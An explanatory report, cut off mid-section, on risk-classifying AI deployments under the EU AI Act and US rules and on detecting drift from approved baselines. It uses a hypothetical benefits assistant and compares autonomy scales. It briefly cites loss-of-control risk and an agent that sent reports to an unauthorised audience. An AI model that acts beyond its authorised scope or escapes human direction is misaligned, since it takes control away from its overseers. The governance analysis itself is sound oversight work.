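# Classifying AI deployments by risk and detecting drift from what was approved

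## What is an approved AI deployment, and how can it drift?

An AI deployment is an AI system in use for a stated purpose, together with its model, tools, data, memory, users and human checks. Before a hospital or government office uses such a system, a regulator or internal committee usually has to approve it. The approver assigns the deployment to a risk class, which determines the duties and controls that apply, and agrees to a particular arrangement of software and people. That arrangement usually changes, for example when staff connect a new tool, the supplier updates the model, or the official who signs off the results gets busy and starts to skim them. Drift is the difference that develops between the approved arrangement and the one in use.

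Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A provider develops a system or markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The Act reserves the label "high-risk" for certain products and uses. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the legal requirements.

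### Why approval attaches to the deployment

The thing to approve is an AI system, of which the model is one part. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the line between "model" and "system" ambiguous across them. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, models are likewise essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. The European Commission explains in its AI Act help pages that AI agents, which plan and carry out chains of actions through other software, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems, since they usually have some form of interface.

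The distinction can determine who is held responsible for harm. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted a chat application's developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of their application had led the model to produce the material.

A model on its own has no users and no assigned task, so an approver has little to assess. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's regulatory position depends on the domain it works in, the kind of external action it takes, and whose rights the action affects. Internal architecture matters little, since most agents share the same design, a language model that calls tools.

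The same agent can also run under different permissions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can find gaps in data and start the jobs that fill them in one multistep workflow. In that deployment, a human supervisor approves the consequential actions because starting a job in error carries serious operational risk. Another deployment could let the agent recommend repairs but leave people to carry them all out. Approving only the agent would not establish which of these deployments the organisation may run.

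There is also a practical reason. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the knowledge an approver needs is spread along the supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use the models, while the organisation using the system knows the use but may not know the limitations. An approver can compare the two only when somebody describes a concrete deployment.

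The model still matters. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is an example. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues note that the model itself may already have contained the disputed personal data, which changes to the service could not remove from the model. The approval should therefore include the model version as one component among several.

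The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) bases its procedure on context. It addresses the risk that future AI systems will escape human direction. Because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would lead to this, the procedure focuses on what an organisation can set today: the environment and use case, the resources the system can reach, and what it may do with them. For example, a system that transcribes archival documents for the military and one that helps select targets share an environment, but only the targeting system counts as high-stakes.

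Stix and colleagues work through the example of a system that manages an email inbox. The initial proposal gives it internet access, a calendar, the user's file system and the power to delete messages. They remove internet access and deletion, because answering mail requires neither. They then narrow the rest, so that the system might see one folder instead of the whole file system, a calendar that shows only free and busy times, and the current email thread instead of the entire inbox. These permissions suit that particular system and inbox. They advise going through the questions again at regular intervals and whenever the risk profile changes, such as when a more capable system replaces the current one or the user starts handling more confidential information in the inbox.

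Swapping the model leaves a trace in the settings, but a shift to more confidential mail may not. For example, if the user starts discussing a divorce in the software, the old approval no longer fits, even though the software hasn't changed.

### What the baseline records

Detecting whether a deployment has drifted from its approval requires a record of what the approval covered. This record, the approved baseline, contains the configuration, purpose and test results on which the approver based the decision. Computer security has long used the same idea. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *baseline configuration* as a set of specifications that the people responsible have formally reviewed and accepted as of a certain date. After that, any change has to go through a change control procedure.

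*Annex IV* of the EU AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document, including the system's intended purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier versions, the other software it interacts with, and the human oversight it needs. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. The provider must also describe any "pre-determined changes". Medical-device regulation in the United States has a similar instrument, the predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests for each, and which the regulator approves in advance.

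Annex IV has no separate entry for memory, and the provider who fills it in often doesn't know which files a particular office will connect. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a fuller record for agents, modelled on the bill of materials that lists a software product's components. It covers the model, its prompts, tools and their permissions, memory, data sources, autonomy, logs, and approval gates, where an agent must wait for a person. The paper compares this record with three older inventory formats on 16 things a reviewer might need to know. The older formats covered between one and two, and the new record covered 14. Dutta and Moharir drew up the comparison themselves, so the score is weak evidence of quality. But it does show that an organisation with only a component list has nowhere to note that an agent may now send email without asking.

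For example, a public benefits office might give its officers an assistant that looks up the law. The baseline for this version 0 might read as follows.

| Item | Version 0 of the benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding general legal references for officers who decide benefit claims |
| Model | One named version of a commercial language model |
| Instructions | A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to cite statutes and guidance and to leave individual claims alone |
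| Tools | A search function |
| Data access | Legislation and the office's own guidance; no case files |
| Memory | None between sessions |
| Users | Benefits officers |
| Human checks | An officer reads the cited text and decides the claim |
| Test results | Share of test questions for which the assistant found the right provision, with date and signature |

### Four kinds of drift

Configuration drift is a difference between a deployment's current settings or components and the approved baseline. Even a small difference counts. *KYA* (2026), which proposes a monitoring layer for autonomous systems, gives the example of a one-line edit to a system prompt. The edit changes the policy the agent follows, but the usual tools for observing the agent's behaviour don't detect the edit.

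Behavioural drift is a change in what the system does while its recorded configuration stays the same. Persistent memory, which is information a system keeps from one session or case and uses in later ones, can cause this drift because its contents grow while the memory setting stays the same. Reed and colleagues use the term "runtime behavioural drift", borrowed from Nannini and colleagues, for a shift in an agent's operational profile through accumulated interaction. Drift can also occur when a provider changes how its model behaves or when the documents the system searches change. *KYA* states explicitly that its configuration check detects neither of these changes.

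Some change is expected, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment. It is hard to decide when anticipated adaptation becomes a substantial modification, the EU term for an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose.

Behaviour can also go wrong without any single output looking wrong. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an investment reporting agent that sent emails with correct returns and benchmark comparisons, but to an audience other than the authorised one. The mismatch showed only in the sequence of queries behind the emails, so a compliance officer reading any one email would have found nothing to object to. The financial regulator's guidance requires a person to review high-risk output before it reaches the user. That is a sensible control for wrong figures or bad recommendations, but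 it could not have caught this mismatch.

A change of use happens when people use a deployment for a purpose, or on people or cases, that the approval did not cover. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) lists repurposing beyond the original scope as one source of failure after deployment, and proposes certificates that are valid only for a specific scope and a limited time. In the benefits office, the use would change if the fraud team borrowed the assistant, even if its settings stayed the same.

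Oversight erosion occurs when people check the system less well, although their formal duty to check it stays the same. For example, an officer who used to compare each answer with the statute now reads only the summary. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in this position will at some point stop exercising independent judgment and rubber-stamp what the AI suggests, a tendency with its own research literature. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) maps the risks of workplace agents and rates 79% of those that involve eroding human capability as "limited" in severity, and at most 0.1% as "critical". These figures rate possible harms, not actual incidents, but they fit a problem that builds up slowly and never sets off an alarm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses how ordinary variations in work combine and finds that a control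 structure operating as designed can lose its safety margin through everyday use, without any component failing.

### Declared and implicit controls

Approvals depend on both declared and implicit controls. A declared control is a safeguard written into the approval, such as a required human sign-off. An implicit control works in practice although nobody wrote it down as a safeguard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from office work. People work slowly enough for a colleague to step in before a mistake spreads, and they think independently, so they do not all make the same mistake at once. Procedures built around human staff rely on both of these controls, and both can disappear if agents replace the staff, even if every written procedure stays in place.

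A setting is a declared control only if someone has recorded that the deployment depends on it and what it protects against. The baseline above lists memory as "none between sessions" without either note, so whoever later switches memory on will see it as a convenience feature and won't realize they may be removing a safeguard. In the inbox example, Stix and colleagues state that they restrict memory to keep the system from leaking the contents of other emails, which makes the restriction a declared control.

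The benefits assistant now grows in three steps.

Version 1 stores information about applicants and uses it in later cases, so an officer who asks about housing support for a lone parent no longer has to explain the family's situation again. This removes an implicit control, because sessions no longer start clean. A mistaken remark that the applicant lived with a partner, which version 0 would have discarded when the session closed, can now affect the answers in the next case. The officer handling that case may never learn where the remark came from.

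Version 2 recommends whether an applicant is eligible. Before this, officers had to apply the legal rules to the facts themselves to reach a decision. Nobody had listed that as a safeguard because it was part of the job. Officers can still do this reasoning, but they can now skip it and produce a decision that looks the same in the file. Some of the variation between officers is also lost, because if the assistant misreads a rule, the error reaches all of them.

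Version 3 sends the decision unless an officer objects within 48 hours. This openly changes the written check from a decision by an officer to a chance to object. It also removes an implicit control, which was that nothing was sent if the officer did nothing. Under version 2, an unopened file left the applicant waiting, but a refusal could not go out unread, as it now can over a long weekend. The pace of human work also no longer limits how many decisions are sent. An autonomy level grades how much a system does before a person must decide or can intervene. On the five-grade scale in *Recursive Governance* (2026), this change is a single step, from explicit approval of every action to actions that execute after a timeout.

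Whether any of these changes counts as drift depends on how it came about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for relaxing approval requirements once agents have demonstrated reliability. If the office collects evidence of reliability, decides on version 3 and obtains a new approval, version 3 becomes the new baseline and there is no drift. If a software update introduces the 48-hour rule as a default, that is configuration drift. An unapproved version 2 is also a change of use, because advising on a named person's claim is a different purpose from finding the law.

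A deployment's scope may be harder to reduce than to expand. The systems-thinking study found that published governance frameworks specify who has the authority to expand the scope but not who can reduce it. An officer who wanted to return to version 1 might find that no one has the authority to order it.

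## How does the law decide which AI uses are high-risk?

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels by the harm they could cause, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The top level covers nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers bear most of the Act's duties, including conformity assessment, detailed documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency rules, and the Act does not regulate the rest.

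Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device, or if its purpose appears on a list in Annex III. The benefits assistant is stand-alone software, so only the list matters for it.

The article is short, and the Act requires the Commission to explain it with practical examples. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a law firm's briefing from June, reports no formal timeline for a final version, only a plan to agree on that version before the high-risk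 rules take effect. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, puts the planned adoption at the end of 2026.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is still the best available evidence of how authorities will apply Article 6, though the final text could classify some uses differently.

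### When the test starts to apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original Act's start dates from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. According to its recitals, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

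That timeline also gives 29 May 2026 as the date the two institutions adopted the regulation, but the regulation's own record shows that Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

High-risk systems put on the market before the start date get further relief, because the Act applies to them only once their design changes significantly. If even one unit was on the market before then, later units of the same type and model get the same relief. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that starts using an eligibility tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without the high-risk duties, provided that nobody significantly redesigns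 it. This gives the office a reason to avoid changing the design and to describe any change it does make as minor.

### The product-safety route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body does the checking. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

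Under the amending regulation's new definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or non-safety quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

On this route, a system can qualify because of the consequences of its failure as well as its purpose. For example, a provider might design software that predicts demand for a lift, purely for the convenience of a shorter wait. The software is still a safety component if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open, but not if the worst it can do is send the lift to the wrong floor.

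The regulation also narrowed the other condition. A third-party assessment no longer counts if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. According to the recitals, a high-risk AI component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use an outside body, and manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where product law allows it. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft guidelines interpret the assessment condition broadly, so more AI in regulated products may be high-risk than businesses had assumed. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the draft treats "safety component" as having its own meaning under the AI Act, regardless of its meaning in other product laws. The Commission published that interpretation before the legislators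 adopted the new definition, so this part of the draft is the most likely to need revision.

The regulation moved machinery into a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The list in Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
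- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only a few specific uses in each of these areas count as high-risk. Under essential services, the uses are deciding on public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

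A small difference can decide whether a use is high-risk. In the European Commission's draft, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo falls outside the biometric uses, because it only confirms that the person is who they claim to be. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes remote biometric identification, which is on the list. Drift monitoring therefore needs to cover new database connections, since one can change the system's legal class even if the camera and the traveller's experience stay the same.

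Whether a fraud detection system is high-risk depends on the wording of the entry that covers its use. The creditworthiness entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The benefits entry has no such exception, and the Commission treats a system that flags suspicious benefit applications as high-risk, even if a case handler then investigates, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A system that only assigns applications to officials falls outside the benefits entry because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility.

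### Purpose and the human check

The Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under Annex III. Human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't affect the classification. A system that evaluates benefit claims is on the list whether it issues decisions itself or passes its results to an officer. Article 14 requires human oversight for systems that are already high-risk.

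The provider defines the purpose. According to the general part of the European Commission's draft, both contracts and the provider's own documents count, and all of them must be consistent. A provider that presents an assistant as suitable for almost any office task, without clearly excluding high-risk uses, will generally be taken to intend those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants.

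Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports that business groups worry the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. The concern is reasonable for suppliers whose products really can do almost anything, because they would have to list and exclude uses they never had in mind. But without a rule like this, suppliers could sell an assistant to benefits offices and avoid the high-risk duties by describing its purpose as "productivity".

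The Commission also judges linked components together. Suppose a benefits office uses one module to extract an applicant's income from payslips, another to compare it with the legal threshold, and a third to draft the letter. Each looks like a small clerical step, but together they shape the decision, so the Commission would classify the combination as a single high-risk system. It applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component can stay outside the high-risk system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed results into the examination of an individual case.

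The draft is less clear about how far this rule extends to agents. One paragraph applies it when the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph could be read to deny the exemptions to any system that is part of an agentic system, without that condition. On this broader reading, a tool that only removes duplicate files would lose its exemption because an agent calls it. The narrower reading better fits the Commission's stated aim of stopping providers from splitting a system to escape the rules.

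### The four exemptions

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and it names four kinds of task that qualify. A system needs to fit only one of them, with no further assessment of whether it is dangerous. The Commission wants all four read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They do not apply to systems classified as high-risk through the product-safety route.

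The exemption for a *narrow procedural task* covers clerical work such as converting documents into text, filing them in fixed folders or finding exact duplicates. A system that does this for visa applications can be exempt. It loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranks them by their value, because it is then assessing what the official should read.

An AI may *improve the result of a completed human activity*, for example by flagging contradictions or linking each conclusion to the evidence. The person must have finished the work first, and the AI may not produce a substantially different answer or alter anyone's rights. The Commission notes that lawmakers chose the word "improve" rather than "review".

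*Detecting patterns in past decisions.* A system may compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out departures, such as a teacher starting to grade more harshly. Its findings may lead to a changed decision only after a person has properly reconsidered the case. To make that possible, the system should explain the departures it flags. It may not work out its own criteria from the earlier decisions and propose a new result.

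Searching, indexing and linking files before an assessment begins can qualify as a preparatory task, because these steps organize the files without evaluating anything. The system may also give the official general background information, but not a recommendation on the particular case.

The Commission says that a provider cannot get an exemption just by adding a requirement for human involvement, but some of its own exempt examples depend partly on human review. A tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits is exempt, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. A tool that summarises conversations with applicants is exempt in so far as the case handler was present and can check the summary.

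These examples are hard to reconcile with a test based on purpose alone. A summary determines which facts a busy official notices, so it is harmless only if the official also reads the source material. If case handlers stopped opening the medical reports, the documented purpose would stay the same, but the reason for the exemption would be gone.

### Why profiling closes the exemptions

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is otherwise narrow. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

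Whether an AI system does profiling usually depends on the last part, because AI systems always process data automatically and many of them handle personal data. The last part requires a prediction, assessment or judgement about the person. Predicting who is likely to stop looking for work would be profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

A system can lose an exemption by profiling people other than those it makes decisions about. The Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring. The tool might have qualified for the exemption on past decisions, but it doesn't because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, which is profiling. A benefits office that added staff performance scores to a quality-control tool could lose the exemption for the same reason.

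### Self-assessment, registration and Article 80

The provider decides whether an exemption applies, and no authority has to agree beforehand. The provider must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. Under the Commission's draft, the assessment should describe the system's purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask for the document at any time.

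The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission's proposal for the amending regulation would have abolished this duty for exempt systems, but the European Parliament and Council kept it and shortened the entry. From the relevant section of Annex VIII, they deleted point 7, a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and point 9, the list of member states where the system was available. An entry still names the exemption the provider relies on, but outsiders can no longer read the reasoning behind it.

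This matters because the safeguards against wrong classification apply after the provider has classified its system. Under Article 80, if a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a supposedly exempt system is high-risk, it evaluates the system. If it confirms the suspicion, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules can also be fined. Authorities may use the database for their checks, but it now contains less information that could raise a suspicion. They can still demand the full assessment of a system, but they first need to identify which system to ask about.

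A larger gap is that a provider who concludes that its system was never covered by Annex III has nothing to register, whereas one who accepts that it is covered and then claims an exemption must register. If the first provider is wrong, the database has no record of the system, and an authority will probably learn of the mistake only from a complaint, an incident or its own inspection.

### Classifying the benefits assistant

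If a supplier sells the benefits assistant and its documents describe each version accurately, the four versions would probably be classified as follows under the draft guidelines.

| Version | What changes | Probable class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finds general legal references | Exempt, but registered | Preparatory task |
| 1 | Remembers applicants and uses their details in later answers | High-risk in most forms | Answers fit an individual claim; inferences about a person are profiling |
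| 2 | Recommends whether an applicant is eligible | High-risk | Evaluates eligibility |
| 3 | Sends the decision unless an officer objects within 48 hours | High-risk | Same purpose as version 2 |

Version 0 closely matches one of the Commission's examples, a system that gives officials the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits decision. Such a system does not analyse the case, so its task can count as preparatory.

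Version 0 only narrowly avoids being high-risk, though. The Commission also describes a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application. It classifies that chatbot as high-risk because its answers are specific to the case and influence the result, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. An officer using version 0 could likewise type in an applicant's circumstances and ask whether the rule covers them. The difference between version 0 and the high-risk chatbot therefore depends on version 0's standing instruction to leave individual claims alone and on how reliably the model follows it.

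Version 1 can lose the exemption even if it does no profiling. It carries an applicant's details into later questions, so its legal answers now fit one person's claim. That looks much more like the high-risk chatbot than the reference tool. A more limited form of version 1 might keep the exemption, since the Commission would exempt a chatbot that only returns facts from the file, such as the applicant's age.

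Memory becomes profiling when the assistant starts to draw conclusions about the applicant. Storing the statement "two children, lives alone" is processing of personal data, but it doesn't evaluate the applicant. If the assistant combines several old remarks and infers that the applicant probably has a partner at home, or tends to report income late, it is assessing that person's circumstances or reliability, and no exemption is available. A language model with a free-text memory can both store remarks and draw such inferences within one conversation, so a supplier that wants to avoid profiling would need to restrict how the model uses the memory as well as what it stores.

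Version 2 is a simple case. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The system is high-risk even though the handler makes the final decision.

Version 3 falls in the same class as version 2 because its purpose is still to decide on benefits. For an applicant, the risk of a refusal that nobody at the office has read may be the most important change, and the Act deals with it through its oversight requirement. The office would have to show that a 48-hour chance to object amounts to effective human oversight, which is hard if objections are rare and the files often go unopened.

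### American tests that weigh the output or the human role

Under several American rules, coverage depends partly on human involvement or on how much weight the system's output carries. The rules differ in how much a human check can affect coverage.

California goes furthest in excluding systems from its rules when a human checks their output. In 2025 the state's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology, defined as technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for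 it.

California counts a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a signature alone is not enough. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the agency dropped that wording.

The regulations apply to businesses rather than government offices. If a lender uses an assistant like version 2, and its loan officers study each file and sometimes overrule the recommendation, the system is outside the rules. If the officers gradually start to accept every recommendation unread, the system comes under the rules, even though the software hasn't changed. Coverage depends on what staff actually do, so a loss of oversight can change a system's legal status. This is hard to prove because the lender has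 little reason to record that its staff have stopped reading, and a regulator cannot see it from the product documents.

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers US federal agencies' own use of AI. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or safety. This definition applies with or without human oversight. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on requests for important federal benefits.

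In a federal benefits agency, version 0 would probably fall outside the definition, because a statute search is not the basis for a refusal. Version 3 would almost certainly fall within it. Version 2 is arguable, since an agency could describe the recommendation as one consideration among several. That description becomes less convincing the more often officers follow the recommendation, so an agency would need data on how often they follow it.

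Colorado's 2024 AI law set a lower threshold. It covered systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one, meaning that their output assists the decision and can alter its outcome. Version 2 would have met this test even with a careful human reviewer, because its recommendation could still alter the outcome. Like the EU, Colorado made exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns in past decisions. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 while they continued to argue over its terms, so the 2024 wording is useful as a drafting example but shouldn't be relied on for current duties in the state.

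### The case for and against classifying by purpose

The strongest argument for the EU approach is that it would be circular to exempt a system from high-risk status because it has a human sign-off. Human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status brings. Once the system was exempt, the law would no longer require the sign-off, and the provider could weaken it without breaching the duty that had made it credible.

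A provider can also establish a system's purpose before the first sale, but it cannot know how carefully officers will review the results. If some officers approve results without checking them, a purpose test still keeps the system in the class that requires oversight. An authority can check a stated purpose against manuals and advertisements, whereas the quality of human review is much harder to inspect.

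However, a purpose test treats version 2 and version 3 alike, although officers have much less control over version 3. It also does not cover powerful systems whose uses are not on the list. For example, an agent with permission to delete a company's financial records is not high-risk under Annex III merely because it is dangerous to the company. The Act provides for an annual review of Annex III, and the Commission can add uses or amend the exemptions, but these updates do not measure how much freedom a particular deployment has.

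Another weakness is that the provider defines a system's intended purpose, while much of the drift happens at the deployer. If officers begin to use version 0 to settle individual claims, the provider's documents will still describe a reference tool. Article 25 of the Act has rules for deployers who change a system's purpose, but somebody has to notice the change before the rules can be applied.

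Under the EU test, a system's purpose determines whether it is listed in Annex III, and the influence of its output then determines whether it can be exempted. This is sensible, and for an Annex III system it is probably safer than California's test, because a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by promising that staff will be attentive. It works less well where an exemption itself assumes they will be, as with the medical summaries. The Commission could fix this in the final guidelines by asking whether a summary would still have little influence if the official read nothing else. Many summaries would fail that test, and their providers would have to meet the high-risk duties.

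## How can autonomy, memory and human oversight be graded?

The EU AI Act puts versions 2 and 3 of the benefits assistant in the same class, although only version 3 can refuse a claim without anyone at the office reading it. To capture that difference, an approver has to record how much the system does alone, what it remembers, and what people can still stop it from doing. Each of these needs a definition, a scale, and a test that a second assessor could repeat with the same result.

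### Three scales for autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the grading of automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The framework adopts a newer five-level scale for its own autonomy grades.

That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs on benchmarks, and from agency, which is its capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

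Each level is named after the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels using the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

- L1, operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms.
- L2, collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over the agent's task at any time.
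- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on a consequential action.
- L5, observer: the agent writes the report alone. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

*Recursive Governance* grades an agent by when a person reviews its actions. At grade 1 someone explicitly approves every action, and at grade 2 actions execute after a timeout unless someone intervenes. At grade 3 a person reads the action logs once a day. At grade 4 a person reviews only exceptions, and at grade 5 nobody reviews individual actions.

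The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of AI system in aviation, based on who holds authority. A Level 0 system analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system can decide and act under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

EASA's March 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, explains the boundaries between the levels. At Level 1, the end user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions, but the user can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or plays no part (3B). Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot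 Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, describes the same sublevels.

EASA classifies systems by their level of authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion, according to an agency statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Grading the two separately keeps possible damage from affecting the autonomy grade, since a trivial function and a dangerous one can have the same level of authority.

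### Where the scales disagree

None of the three scales was made for benefits offices, but their definitions are general enough to try there. The table adds a hypothetical version 4, which sends decisions immediately, while a supervisor only reads the day's log.

| Arrangement | User's role (L1 to L5) | Timing of review (1 to 5) | Aviation level (0 to 3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0: finds legal provisions on request | L1 | 1 | 1A |
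| Version 2: analyses the claim, and an officer accepts or rejects the recommendation | L4 | 1 | 1B |
| Version 3: sends the decision after 48 hours unless an officer objects | Between L4 and L5 | 2 | 2 or 3A |
| Version 4: sends the decision at once, and a supervisor reads the log | L5 | 3 | 3A or 3B |

The two scales differ most on version 2. The assistant does the whole analysis and needs the officer only to sign off, which makes the officer an approver, one step from the top of the first scale. The same arrangement is at the bottom of the second scale because nothing happens without explicit approval. If the officer worked through the file personally and asked the assistant for help along the way, the grade on the first scale would fall to L1 or L2 with no change to the software.

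Version 3 does not properly fit any of the user roles. The officer can approve a decision by staying silent, whereas an L4 user has to approve it actively. The officer can also stop a single decision, which an L5 user cannot do. Its level on the aviation scale depends on how closely officers follow the cases and whether they count as able to override "at any time". The latter seems doubtful, because their right to object ends when the letter goes out.

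Version 4 is in the middle of one scale and at or near the top of the others. The supervisor can correct a wrong refusal found in the evening log, but the applicant may already have read it.

Role labels and level numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such taxonomies, reproduces a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user has these roles, in the opposite order. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) counts its five levels from zero, so its level 4 is the highest. An approval that records "autonomy level 4" therefore needs to name the scale and preferably quote the definition.

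For detecting drift, the timing of review is the most useful of the three, because an assessor can check what happens when nobody responds. But it doesn't show that the officer stopped doing the legal analysis in version 2, so an office would benefit from recording both the timing of review and who does the analysis. Deployments one grade apart may also carry similar risk. Feng and colleagues consider an L5 agent that can earn money by itself about as risky as an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

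### Testing an autonomy grade

Feng and colleagues don't think capability benchmarks can establish an agent's autonomy level, because the level can change while the agent's abilities stay the same. Reading the agent's code takes few resources but doesn't show how the agent interacts with users. They sketch an alternative, the *assisted evaluation*.

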